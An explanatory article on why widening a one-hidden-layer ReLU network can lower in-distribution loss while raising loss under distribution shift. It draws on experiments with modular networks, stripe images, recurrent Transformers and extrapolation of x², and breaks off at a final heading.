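# Why widening a neural network can lower its loss on the training distribution and raise it elsewhere

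## Hidden width, training fit and loss under a changed distribution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs are close to the correct answers on a set of examples. The network's width, chosen before training, is the number of units that compute side by side in a layer. A wider network can represent more functions and usually fits its training data more closely. In some experiments, widening a network makes it more accurate on inputs like its training data but less accurate on unlike ones, while in others it improves accuracy on both. The effect is easiest to follow in a network with a single hidden layer, which one line of algebra describes completely.

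### The network and its bends

The two-layer ReLU network turns an input x into an output by the formula

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + c, with i running from 1 to H.

Each term of the sum is one hidden unit. The unit multiplies the input by its weights wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function, max(0, z), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output layer multiplies each unit's result by aᵢ, sums the products and adds c. The hidden width H is the number of hidden units. For an input of d numbers, the network has H(d + 2) + 1 adjustable numbers, so doubling H roughly doubles that number.

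When the input is a single number x, unit i is flat on one side of the point x = −bᵢ/wᵢ and a sloping straight line on the other. Adding it to the sum therefore adds one bend to f at that point, where the slope changes by aᵢ|wᵢ|. The whole network is a chain of straight segments with at most H bends. For example, the three units in max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) form a tent that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and stays there.

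The number of useful bends is at most H. *Best free knot linear spline approximation and its application to neural networks* (2024) points out that some bends may coincide and others may fall outside the interval that matters. *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer* (2024) shows by construction that k + 1 units are always enough for a chain of k segments.

More bends allow a closer fit to a curve. If a straight line meets a smooth curve g at two bends a distance h apart, it misses the curve between them by at most h²·max|g″|/8, where g″ measures how sharply the curve turns. Halving the spacing cuts this maximum error to a quarter, but no finite number of bends removes the error completely. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network of twelve hidden units to trace a circle and got a twelve-cornered polygon, with a radius wrong by up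 to 0.08.

By the universal approximation theorem, a sufficiently wide network of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. In *Tutorial 1*, a Neuromatch Academy lesson on depth and width, Mel de Fontenay stresses that the width may have to be enormous and that the theorem establishes only that a good network exists, not that training will find it. In *Tutorial 2*, another Neuromatch lesson, Dipani and Pitkow fit 100 units to the curve 1/(x + 0.01) for x between 0 and 10. After training, about 80 percent of the bends were below x = 1, where the curve is steep. Roughly 68 percent had already been there at random initialization, so training moved fewer bends than their final positions suggest. The fit near zero remained poor.

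### Training loss, ID loss and OOD loss

A loss is an average error, often the average squared difference between the network's output and the correct answer. The training loss averages over the training examples. Let P be the distribution those examples came from and Q a different distribution. The in-distribution (ID) loss, L_P, averages over new inputs from P, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) loss, L_Q, averages over inputs from Q. Many papers call the ID loss "test error", which readers can easily mistake for a measure of performance on any new data.

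In *Tutorial 2*, the Neuromatch lesson on double descent, Saxe and Muthukumar train a network on ten points from a sine curve between −π and π. They hold the first layer at random values and solve for the output weights. With two hidden units, the network fits both the training points and the rest of the curve poorly. With five, it fits both better, but still imperfectly. The test points cover the same interval as the training points, so the test error estimates in-distribution loss. Points between π and 2π would give an out-of-distribution loss, which the ten training points do not constrain.

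Zero training loss and zero ID loss do not determine OOD loss, because two functions that agree wherever training inputs occur can differ anywhere else. Suppose every input from P lies between −1 and 1. The unit max(0, x − 1) outputs zero on that interval. Adding this unit to the network with output weight a changes the output at x = 3 by 2a but leaves the training loss and ID loss unchanged, however large a is. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight according to its effect on the training loss. Because this unit has no effect on that loss, its weights keep their random starting values.

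Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, prove this for a simple case. They arrange n points in a cycle, and the learner must map each point to its successor. The training distribution P is uniform over all the points but one, and the changed distribution Q contains only the point left out. If the learner may choose any function, some choice has an ID loss of 0 and an OOD loss of 1, the worst possible. The proposition shows only that such a function exists. Which of the many perfect fits a real network learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure, and changing the width can change which one it learns.

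### Three kinds of shift

*Tutorial 1*, by Solodzhuk, Mao and Lindsay, defines a distribution shift as a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. This definition is too broad to study without further restriction. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) constructs a case in which any reduction in loss on the training distribution worsens predictions on a particular other distribution, so a model can avoid the harm only by not learning. An out-of-distribution (OOD) loss is therefore meaningful only for a stated distribution Q. Many experiments are limited to covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same.

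The simplest change in distribution is to test on inputs outside the training range. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learned to infer a linear rule from examples with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. Their mean squared error was 0.000009 at the training scale and about 27 at ten times that scale. Multiplying both inputs and coefficients by ten can account for at most a 10,000-fold increase in error, but the error grew about three-million-fold. Training on the range from −5 to 5 reduced the error at the larger scale to 1.61 but raised the error at the original scale to 0.01.

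A shift can also change only how familiar input values are combined. For example, a network might be trained to add two numbers, each 0 or 1, on the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), but not (1, 1). The network max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) gives the right sum in all four cases. Adding a third unit, a·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), keeps the training fit perfect because the unit outputs zero on all three training pairs, but it changes the network's output for (1, 1) to 2 + a.

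In the remaining kind of shift, a spurious feature of the input predicts the label in training but not afterwards. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) uses the example of handwritten digits whose colour happens to match the label. A model can reach zero error by using colour and ignoring the digit's shape, but it fails once the colours change. This too is a covariate shift, because the mix of images changes while the correct label for each image stays the same.

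### Structured and unstructured networks

An unstructured network is fully connected, so every hidden unit receives every input, and neither the wiring nor the units reflect how the task is composed. A structured network has wiring, shared weights or an activation function that matches a known regularity of the task. In the addition example, suppose a designer lets each hidden unit receive only x₁ or only x₂, which rules out the unit that caused the error. The network then has the form f(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + c, so f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0). If it fits the three training pairs perfectly, it must output 2 for (1, 1) at any width.

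Xue and colleagues get a similar effect on their cycle by requiring the learned function to be some other function applied k times. For suitable values of k, the only such function with zero in-distribution loss is the correct one.

Building structure into a network helps only if the structure is correct. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) compares monolithic networks with networks built from separate modules. If a modular network is still allowed to use an unstable predictor, it can fail along with the monolithic one when that predictor changes, while a network restricted to the causes of the target does not. Rocha and colleagues argue that every known repair of this kind requires a person to supply the correct structure in advance.

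### Double descent, and two ways of training

The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model can first fit every training example exactly. For the ten points on the sine curve, it is about ten hidden units, because ten output weights must then satisfy ten equations. In the classical account, ID loss follows a U-shaped curve, falling as a larger model captures more of the real pattern and rising once the model also fits the noise in its examples. In double descent, ID loss falls, peaks near the interpolation threshold and then falls again. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) uses the term "benign overfitting" for the favourable outcome beyond the peak, in which the model reproduces even the noisy training examples and still predicts new ones well.

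In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues saw the peak when they widened the layers of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 15 percent of the labels deliberately made wrong. The error was highest for networks barely large enough to fit the training set. Without added label noise, the peak was much smaller and easy to miss.

In *Double Descent Demystified* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues trace the peak in linear regression to three conditions, all of which are necessary. The training inputs vary, but only slightly, in some direction; even the best available model leaves errors associated with that direction; and the test inputs vary a good deal along it. Well past the threshold, many solutions fit the data, and gradient descent starting from zero weights converges to the one with the smallest weights, which reduces the model's swings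 between training points. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same peak in terms of bias and variance. As width grows, the systematic part of the error (bias) keeps falling, while the part that depends on the particular training sample (variance) rises and then falls.

Width can also change how a network trains. In the lazy regime, the hidden units barely change from their random starting values, and training mainly adjusts the output weights. In the one-input network, the bends therefore stay close to their random starting positions while training adjusts how sharp each one is. In the feature-learning regime, or rich regime, the hidden units change to suit the task, so the bends move. Very wide networks can reach zero training loss while their weights barely change, but *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) cites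 work in which the regime depends on the size of the starting weights. Infinitely wide networks can also learn features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes a way of scaling the starting weights that preserves feature learning, and it qualifies the common claim that lazy networks learn no features.

The regime can affect what a network learns. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks were trained to judge whether two symbols were the same or different. Lazy networks relied on statistical associations and needed a lot of data, while rich networks formed hidden units that compare the two symbols. A width sweep, which trains the same kind of network at many widths, may change the regime along with H unless the starting weights and learning rate scale suitably.

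### The pattern and its lookalikes

As the hidden width H grows, with the data and training procedure held constant, the loss on the training distribution, L_P, falls towards zero. The loss on the changed distribution, L_Q, falls until some moderate width and then rises by more than the variation between runs from different random starts.

Ordinary overfitting can look the same in a plot of OOD loss alone. But overfitting also raises L_P, so the poor fit to P explains the rise without a distribution shift. Because of double descent, a sweep that stops near the interpolation threshold can also show a rise that wider networks might have reversed. An OOD loss that merely stops improving can look like a worsening one when it is compared with L_P. If L_P drops from 0.1 to 0.001 while L_Q stays at 0.5, the ratio L_Q/L_P grows from 5 to 500, though no network has become worse on Q.

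Under covariate shift there is also a limit on how far the curves can separate. Let p(x) and q(x) be how often an input x occurs under P and Q, and let B be the largest value of q(x)/p(x). Then L_Q ≤ B · L_P, since no error can count more than B times as heavily under Q as under P. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses this bound for shifts between tasks. If B is finite and L_P goes to zero, L_Q must too, so any rise in L_Q is temporary. For the rise to last while L_P goes to zero, Q must include inputs that P never produces, or inputs for which q(x)/p(x) has no upper limit. Suppose that one in a thousand threes in the training distribution is green, and that after the shift all threes are green, with nothing else changed. B is then 1,000, and an ID loss of 0.0001 keeps the OOD loss at or below 0.1 at every width. If the training distribution contains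 no green threes, even an ID loss of zero does not limit the OOD loss.

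## Fully connected networks compared with networks built for the task

When a task is made of parts, an experimenter can easily test a network on inputs that are not in its training data. They can include every part in the training data, hold back some combinations of the parts, and test the network on those.

The most direct test of the width pattern would be to widen a structured network and an unstructured two-layer ReLU network on such a task and measure both losses at every width. The closest experiments do only part of this. Two compare networks without varying the width, one varies the width but has no unfamiliar inputs to test on, and one varies the size of much deeper networks. None shows an unstructured network's OOD loss falling and then rising as the network widens, but they do show how large the gap between the two losses can be in a network that fits well, and what closes it.

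### Training on two quadrants, testing on the other two

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks on a bell-shaped surface over two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)).

The surface is 1 at the centre and falls off equally in every direction. All inputs lay inside a circle of radius 1. The training inputs came only from the two quadrants where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the OOD inputs came from the two where the signs differ. Because this covariate shift leaves the OOD quadrants without training data, a low ID loss puts no limit on the OOD loss.

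In the modular network, x₁ feeds one group of hidden units and x₂ feeds another, and later layers combine their outputs. The fully connected network has the same number of units and layers but includes every possible connection. A bottleneck network has the same shape as the modular network, except that every unit in its first hidden layer receives both inputs. The only regularisation was weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero.

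In the modular network, out-of-distribution loss fell together with in-distribution loss until the two were nearly equal. In the fully connected and bottleneck networks, a large gap remained. Qian and colleagues plot these losses but give no final values. The bottleneck network also had a narrow middle, so a narrow middle alone does not explain the modular network's success. Mixing the inputs in the first layer was enough to lose the benefit.

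The result does not depend on the bell shape. Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison on functions of the form χ(ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)), where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ were sine waves with random frequencies and phases. They trained the networks on random patches of the plane and tested them on other patches. All three designs did about equally well on the training patches, but the two with mixed inputs did much worse than the third on the test patches.

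They also varied how much of the circle the networks were trained on, gradually opening a pair of fans centred on the diagonal from nothing to the whole circle. The modular network recovered the entire surface once the fans covered two full quadrants. The other two networks improved slowly and came close only when the fans covered almost everything, leaving few unfamiliar inputs. These comparisons show that an unstructured network can have a low ID loss and a high OOD loss on a task where a structured network has a low loss on both. The comparisons do not vary the width, so they do not show whether a narrower fully connected network would have done better.

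### Why separate channels recombine correctly

The bell surface can be computed by squaring each input, adding the squares, and applying exp(−2s) to the sum s. The modular network can follow the same steps. Qian and colleagues examined the output of each group of units after training and found a parabola in that group's own input, apart from a change of scale and a constant.

The test point (0.5, −0.5) is a new pair of inputs, but each part of the network receives a value it also received in training. The first channel receives x₁ = 0.5 and outputs 0.25. The second receives x₂ = −0.5, which appeared in training alongside a negative x₁, and also outputs 0.25. The later layers receive the sum, 0.5, as they did for the training point (0.5, 0.5), and correctly return exp(−1), about 0.37.

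A fully connected network can break this arrangement with idle units like the one in the addition example, and a wider network can have more of them. One such unit here, max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1), outputs zero at every training point but 0.4 at the test point (0.7, −0.7).

Idle units probably explain little of the gap in this experiment, however, because weight decay shrinks the weights of any unit that doesn't improve the fit. Active units can cause the same harm if their effects cancel on the training data. Qian and colleagues describe this for networks that compute four separate functions of four inputs. The correct first output is f₁(x₁), but an unstructured network can produce f₁(x₁) + g₁(x₂, x₃, x₄), where the terms of g₁ add up to zero during training. If something later stops the terms from cancelling, the output is wrong. When Qian and colleagues added noise to the hidden units at test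 time, networks with mixed wiring lost more accuracy than networks that had learned separate channels, provided there was enough training data for the channels to form.

Processing each input in a separate channel narrows the set of functions a network can learn, but more than one of them can still fit the training data. In about two or three of 20 random starts, the modular network fitted both training quadrants and still failed on the others. In a simple version of this failure, each channel squares its input but keeps the original sign, and the later layers apply exp(−2|s|) to the sum s. At (0.5, 0.5), the sum is 0.5 and the network returns the correct value, 0.37. At (0.5, −0.5), the channels output 0.25 and −0.25, so the sum is 0 and the network returns 1, although the correct value is still 0.37. The learned surface therefore has a false ridge through the test quadrants. Qian and colleagues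 dropped the five highest and five lowest of the 20 runs when averaging OOD losses, so their averages describe a typical run and exclude these failures.

The structured network in the addition example only added its two channels. In a fully connected network, the later layers can also reshape the sum, which gives training another way to fit the data.

The benefit also depends on the target having a form that suits the wiring. Every target in the comparison of the three designs can be written as a function of a sum of two one-input functions. The results therefore do not show what modular wiring does when the target lacks that form, as with a bell stretched along a diagonal, such as exp(−2(x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²)). *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) calls for tests of how far the benefits of built-in structure depend on the encoded knowledge remaining valid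 in the new setting.

### What it takes to find the structure from data

A modular network is a fully connected network with some weights equal to zero, so training a fully connected network could in principle produce the separate channels. Ordinary weight decay does not encourage this separation, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, and a network can mix its channels and unmix them later without increasing that sum.

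Qian and colleagues tried a penalty that multiplies the square of each unit's activity by the squares of its outgoing weights. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 32 units on four separate functions of four inputs. The units separated into four groups with this penalty, but not with ordinary weight decay.

Discovering this structure takes a lot of data. To learn that the first output does not depend on x₂, a network needs examples throughout the input space in which x₂ changes and the other inputs barely move. If m points are enough to learn a function of one input, Qian and colleagues estimate that finding the structure among D inputs takes on the order of D·m^D points. With m = 10 and D = 4, that is about 40,000. A learner given the structure needs only about 10, because each example provides data for all four functions at once. In their experiments, the number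 of examples at which the groups appeared grew exponentially with D. The estimate does not depend on width, so on this account adding units cannot make up for missing data.

### Separate inputs that later layers mix

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving a network disentangled inputs is enough to solve the problem without changing its wiring. In disentangled inputs, each underlying factor has its own units, and no unit responds to more than one factor.

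The network received two coordinates, x and y, and was trained to produce a square image with one blurred spot at that position. No training image had a spot inside a chosen square region, which was either in the centre or in a corner. Each value of x and each value of y still appeared in training, but the pairs inside the region did not. The main network was convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters across the whole image. Fully connected networks behaved similarly.

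Liang and colleagues encoded the coordinates in several ways. In one version, two units held the values of x and y. In others, each coordinate had its own row of units, with one unit or a few neighbouring units active. Some of these encodings let the network draw correct spots a little way inside the missing region, where they overlapped with spots it had seen, but none worked throughout the region.

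When given an unfamiliar position, the network drew several spots instead of one, many of them at the right x or the right y. The image was close to the sum of its average output for the requested x, taken over the y values in the training set, and its average output for the requested y, taken over the x values. A blurred spot is the product of a vertical stripe at x and a horizontal stripe at y, so it is bright only where both coordinates match. The network had instead learned to superimpose memorized images in which either coordinate matched.

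To locate the failure, the researchers measured how independently x and y affected each layer's activity. The two effects were fully separate at the input and became less separate through the network, and the layers distorted the missing region most. This agrees with the bottleneck network's failure on the bell surface. In both experiments, layers that receive all the factors together can undo a separation that exists elsewhere in the network.

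One of the two remedies Liang and colleagues found gives every value of x and every value of y its own map the size of the finished image, and penalises complicated maps. One part of the penalty favours maps built from a few simple patterns, and the other discourages patterns that single out individual positions. Of the four versions they compared, the network without any penalty had the lowest ID error and the highest OOD error. The first part of the penalty alone lowered OOD error slightly. The second part alone lowered it a good deal but raised ID error. Using both gave the lowest OOD error while ID error stayed low.

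The unpenalised network also had separate maps for x and y, but it did not learn the right way to combine them. On the bell surface, networks with separate channels usually did. ID and OOD error also moved in opposite directions in this comparison, as they do in the rising part of the width pattern. But the penalty caused the movement here, and the experiment does not show whether width would have the same effect.

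The other remedy changes the training data. The researchers added images of single stripes, each showing only one coordinate. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross for an unfamiliar pair of coordinates, with the two stripes meeting at the correct position. After it had also been trained on a modest number of ordinary spots outside the missing region, it drew a single spot inside that region.

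Adding stripes to the training data greatly reduced the amount needed. With spots alone, the number of images required to place the spot with 90 percent accuracy grew roughly as N³, where N is the width of the image in pixels, so doubling N multiplied the requirement by about eight. With stripes included, the network needed 2N stripes and about 7N spots, so doubling N only doubled the requirement. The network still had its fully mixed layers, which shows that they could represent the right answer. It had failed earlier because the original data did too little to steer training toward that answer.

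### The volume-ratio argument

If many functions fit the training data but only some recombine the parts correctly, widening the network could make the ones that do harder to find. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a calculation in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They call a solution compositional if it breaks the task into basic operations, or primitives, and each unit draws on only a few others.

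Imagine every possible setting of a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The settings that fit the training data fill some volume of that space, and the compositional settings fill part of that volume. For a network with L hidden layers of H units each, the volume ratio is

ρ(H, L) = (volume of compositional settings that fit) / (volume of all settings that fit).

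It is the chance that a setting drawn at random from all those that fit would be compositional. For a task with P primitives, the proof by Do and colleagues gives

ρ(H, L) ≤ H(H − 1)…(H − P + 1) / H^(PL).

The numerator counts ways of giving each primitive its own unit in the first hidden layer, with H choices for the first primitive, H − 1 for the next, and so on. The remaining units are inactive. The denominator counts ways of fitting the data with copies of the primitives scattered through all L layers. Do and colleagues argue that there are at least H^(PL) of these and that each fills at least as much volume as a compositional arrangement, so the ratio of the two counts gives the bound.

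At large widths the numerator is close to H^P, so the bound shrinks as H^(−P(L−1)). With three primitives and two hidden layers, the compositional share is at most 0.0026 at width 6, 0.00044 at width 12, and about one in 900,000 at width 96. The printed proposition has a smaller denominator, H^(P(L−1)), but its proof and the table of values both use the formula given here. With the printed denominator, the bound for two hidden layers would approach 1 as width grew and would no longer imply dilution.

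A two-layer ReLU network has one hidden layer, so the exponent P(L − 1) is zero and the bound approaches 1. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect compositional solutions to become rarer as the network widens.

The bound also counts settings of the weights, even though OOD loss depends on the function those weights compute. Suppose one unit carries a primitive, and a wider network replaces it with two identical units that each have half the output weight. The wider network computes the same function on every input, but the count excludes it because no single unit is now dedicated to the primitive. The compositional share can therefore fall towards zero while the share of networks that generalise correctly stays the same.

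Gradient descent is also more likely to reach some of the weight settings that fit the training data than others. Do and colleagues suggest that it favours compositional solutions because small changes to their weights raise the loss less, and because each unit in a narrow network gets a clearer training signal. They also argue that almost every fit must be compositional at the smallest adequate width. That conflicts with their own bound, under which at most 0.0026 of the fits at that width are compositional when there are three primitives.

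### The stripe sweep

To test the prediction, Do and colleagues trained networks to add stripe patterns. The input is three numbers, each 0 or 1, which switch three stripe patterns on or off. The output is an 8-by-8-pixel image, the sum of the chosen patterns. The networks had widths of 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 and one to seven hidden layers, with ten trials for each combination. Do and colleagues left out runs that failed to fit.

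For each remaining run, they measured whether the units in the first hidden layer responded mainly to one input or to a mixture. A run counted as compositional if its average score passed a threshold. The share of compositional runs peaked at width 6, the width they had identified from their theory, and declined steadily as the networks widened. The peak stayed at width 6 with three training algorithms and with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.75. When the stripe patterns overlapped, the peak moved to a slightly larger width and was about half as high.

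This is direct but limited evidence that width can change the internal solution a network reaches. With ten trials, one run changes the share by ten percentage points. According to its caption, the published plot is a placeholder, to be replaced by a sweep with 30 trials per combination. The score may also fall with width for a reason unrelated to errors. In the lazy regime, many first-layer units in wide networks stay near their random starting weights, and such units respond to mixtures of inputs even if the output layer combines them perfectly.

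More importantly, the sweep contains no OOD test, because three switches allow only eight inputs and the networks trained on all eight. A network classed as non-compositional could therefore draw every possible image correctly. Leaving the input that turns on all three stripes out of training would have allowed a test on an unfamiliar combination, much like (1, 1) in the addition example. The sweep measures convergence to a particular kind of internal organisation, and the link between that organisation and OOD loss is an assumption.

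The same paper has evidence that the arrangement of connections matters independently of their number. Do and colleagues trained networks to reproduce pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. They then removed units whose responses closely resembled those of other units and retrained the rest, which in one case cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343. The smaller networks showed clearer internal features, such as left-right symmetry. Networks cut to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero on the researchers' measure of compositionality, which is the share of weights that can change slightly while an AI model still recognises the picture. This measures robustness to changes in the weights, not accuracy on new inputs.

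### Extra capacity in a computation the network reuses

A larger network can do much better after the shift when its structure suits the task. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave Transformers a task in which five people each hold a ball of a different colour and pairs of them swap balls. The network receives the starting arrangement and the list of swaps, then outputs who holds which ball at the end. Training examples contained 2 to 10 swaps, and the OOD tests contained 11 to 19, 20 to 40 or 40 to 80.

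The structured network was recurrent and applied the same block of layers once for each swap in the list, so its design reflects that every swap follows the same rule. The comparison network had a fixed depth and passed its input once through a series of blocks with separate weights. Width here means the number of values the network keeps for each item in its input. Each block also contains a two-layer network whose hidden layer is four times as wide, so widening the Transformer widens that layer too.

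The table gives the share of examples on which Jung and colleagues found all five final positions correct, averaged over three random starts.

| Network | Width | Blocks | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 128 | 1 | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Recurrent | 256 | 1 | 96.4% | 12.1% |
| Recurrent | 512 | 1 | 98.0% | 15.1% |
| Recurrent | 256 | 4 | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Fixed depth | 128 | 7 | 28.1% | 0.0% |
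| Fixed depth | 256 | 12 | 38.1% | 0.0% |

The smallest recurrent network and the seven-block fixed network use about the same computation on training examples, and both scored 100 percent on new examples of the training lengths. On longer lists of 20 to 40 swaps, enlarging the recurrent network from one block of width 128 to four blocks of width 256 raised its score from 4.6 to 35.1 percent, while the largest fixed network stayed at zero. That fixed network has about 9.6 million weights, estimated from the size of one block, compared with 3.3 million for the best recurrent network.

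Most of that gain came from changing width and depth together, but widening alone also helped. With a single reused block, OOD accuracy rose from 4.6 to 15.1 percent as the width went from 128 to 512, the reverse of the pattern in which widening eventually does harm. Adding blocks was a better use of weights than adding width. The one-block network of width 512 has more weights than the four-block network of width 256, but its accuracy was less than half as high.

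The fixed networks do not show the harmful pattern either. The larger version did better on 11 to 19 swaps, and both versions scored zero on 20 to 40 swaps, so accuracy could not fall there. Individual positions were right about 20 percent of the time, the same as guessing. A network that becomes more confident in its wrong answers has a higher loss but the same accuracy, so out-of-distribution loss could have risen without changing these scores.

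Reusing the same block at every step was not enough by itself to make a network accurate on longer lists. The recurrent networks in the table received each swap as a single symbol, with no explicit information about its position in the list. When Jung and colleagues gave the smallest one a standard code for absolute position, its score on 11 to 19 swaps dropped from 90.6 to 18.0 percent, while its score at the training lengths stayed at 100 percent. Longer lists contain position codes that did not appear in training. When they also wrote the swaps out as short sentences, the score was 0.3 percent. The repeated block then had to extract each swap from several words before it could apply the rule.

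Even the best network fails as the lists grow. If every swap carried the same chance of error, 90.6 percent accuracy at around 15 swaps would imply about 82 percent at 30. The smallest recurrent network scored 4.6 percent on lists of 20 to 40 swaps, so its errors grow much faster than they would at a constant rate per swap. Running the block more than once per swap recovers some of the lost accuracy. In the one run tested, on a recurrent network with two blocks of width 256, 25 percent more repetitions raised the score on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0 to 29.4 percent, while tripling them gave 24.4 percent. On 40 to 80 swaps, every network scored close to zero at every size.

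## Predicting beyond the range of the training inputs

Longer lists of swaps test whether a network can apply a rule beyond its training range. Fitting a curve is a simpler test of the same ability. Suppose a network learns x² from inputs between −1 and 1 and must then predict the value at x = 3. A low ID loss doesn't limit the error there, but a ReLU network's prediction is still constrained, because its output outside the training range is close to a straight line.

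### Why the curve straightens

Beyond the outermost bend, each hidden unit's output is either zero or a sloping line, so their sum is a straight line that continues indefinitely. With several inputs, the same holds along any ray from the origin, because each unit bends at most once along the ray.

This argument does not show where the last segment begins, and a few bends may lie far outside the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave the first full account in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. Their theorem concerns an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network trained in the lazy regime on squared error. As the input moves away from the origin in a direction v, the slope of the output along v approaches a constant β_v, which depends on the training data and on v. The slope comes within ε of β_v at a distance of order 1/ε from the origin.

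The outputs of ordinary finite networks became nearly linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the outputs there for networks of different depths and widths, and always got an R² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect line. The starting weights may partly explain this. If w and b start as normal random numbers with the same spread, only about 6 percent of the bends, which are at −b/w, fall more than ten units from zero.

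Outside the training data, a network whose output becomes nearly linear along rays from the origin can match only targets that are also nearly linear along those rays. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed to match quadratic, cosine and square-root targets outside the data. With suitable training settings, they matched the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which bends only at the origin when followed along any line through that point. They also extended linear targets correctly, provided the training data covered all directions. Errors outside the data were much larger when some inputs were always positive in training or one input never changed.

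Rocha and colleagues give a current explanation based on what a network can represent exactly. A ReLU network can represent a chain of straight segments exactly, so it can continue one correctly to any distance if the training range contains all of the chain's bends. It learns |x| from an interval around zero and extrapolates with almost no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also a chain of segments, but a network trained on three teeth cannot predict the other forty-seven. When a network approximates x² on the range −3 to 3, its last segment has a slope of about 6 and follows the line 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36.

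In the same test, the output of a network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of 64 units using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU found in many Transformers, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where x² is 40,000. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks with widths from 4 to 128, and the outputs of 14 grew along straight lines on both sides. The exception fit the training data worse than the other networks of its width.

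### x² in ever finer pieces

A two-layer ReLU network with 2/h + 1 units can join exact values of x², spaced h apart from −1 to 1, with 2/h straight pieces. On the piece from a to a + h, the line lies above the curve by (x − a)(a + h − x). The ID loss is the average square of this gap, h⁴/30.

The last piece runs from 1 − h to 1 and has slope 2 − h. Extended to x = 3, it reaches 1 + 2(2 − h) = 5 − 2h. The correct value is 9, so the prediction is 4 + 2h too low.

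With h = 1, the ID loss is 0.033 and the miss at x = 3 is 6. With h = 0.1, the ID loss is 0.0000033 and the miss is 4.2. As h shrinks further, the last piece approaches the tangent 2x − 1, which equals 5 at x = 3, so the miss falls toward 4. Finer pieces alone therefore do not raise the OOD error.

As h falls from 1 to 0.1, the squared error at x = 3 falls, but the ID loss falls proportionally faster, so the ratio of the error to the ID loss grows from about 1,100 to more than five million.

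### Noise in the values

If each joined value also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise stays small between two points because the piece joining them averages their errors. The expected ID loss against the true curve is then h⁴/30 + 0.0067.

Outside the data, the same piece magnifies the errors. Its value at x = 3 is (1 + 2/h) times the last reading minus 2/h times the reading before it. The expected squared error there is

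(4 + 2h)² + 0.01·[(1 + 2/h)² + (2/h)²].

The first term is the error from continuing a curve with a line, and the second comes from the noise.

| Piece length h | Pieces | ID loss, exact values | Squared error at 3, exact values | ID loss, noisy values | Squared error at 3, noisy values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.033 | 36.0 | 0.0400 | 36.1 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.000053 | 19.4 | 0.0067 | 21.6 |
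| 0.1 | 20 | 0.0000033 | 17.6 | 0.0067 | 26.1 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 0.0000002 | 16.8 | 0.0067 | 49.6 |

With noise, the squared error at x = 3 falls until there are about ten pieces and then more than doubles as more are added, while the loss on the training distribution never rises. At h = 0.05, an error of 0.1 in one of the last two readings changes the slope by 2 and the prediction at x = 3 by about 4. Within the range of the training inputs, the same error shifts the curve by at most 0.1.

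These curves have the same shape as the width pattern, but the calculation is not a width sweep, because the number of readings grows with the number of pieces, from 3 when h = 1 to 41 when h = 0.05. If the number of readings, n, is instead fixed and the readings are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the last piece holds about n·h/2 readings, whose positions have a variance of h²/12. A least-squares line fitted to that piece alone has a slope with variance of about 24σ²/(n·h³), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is a special case of the variance formula for any model that is linear in its fitted weights. Halving the piece's length multiplies the variance of the slope by eight.

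With 1,000 readings and σ = 0.1, the expected squared error at x = 3 is about 19.6 for h = 0.2, 18.7 for h = 0.1 and 24.7 for h = 0.05. More data delays the rise but does not prevent it. The ID loss now rises too. If every piece has its own fitted line, shortening the pieces from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the expected ID loss from about 0.0004 to 0.0008, because each line is fitted to fewer readings. With the data fixed, this is ordinary overfitting, but it would barely show inside the training range, where the rise is about 15,000 times smaller than at x = 3.

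### Whether wider networks use the extra bends

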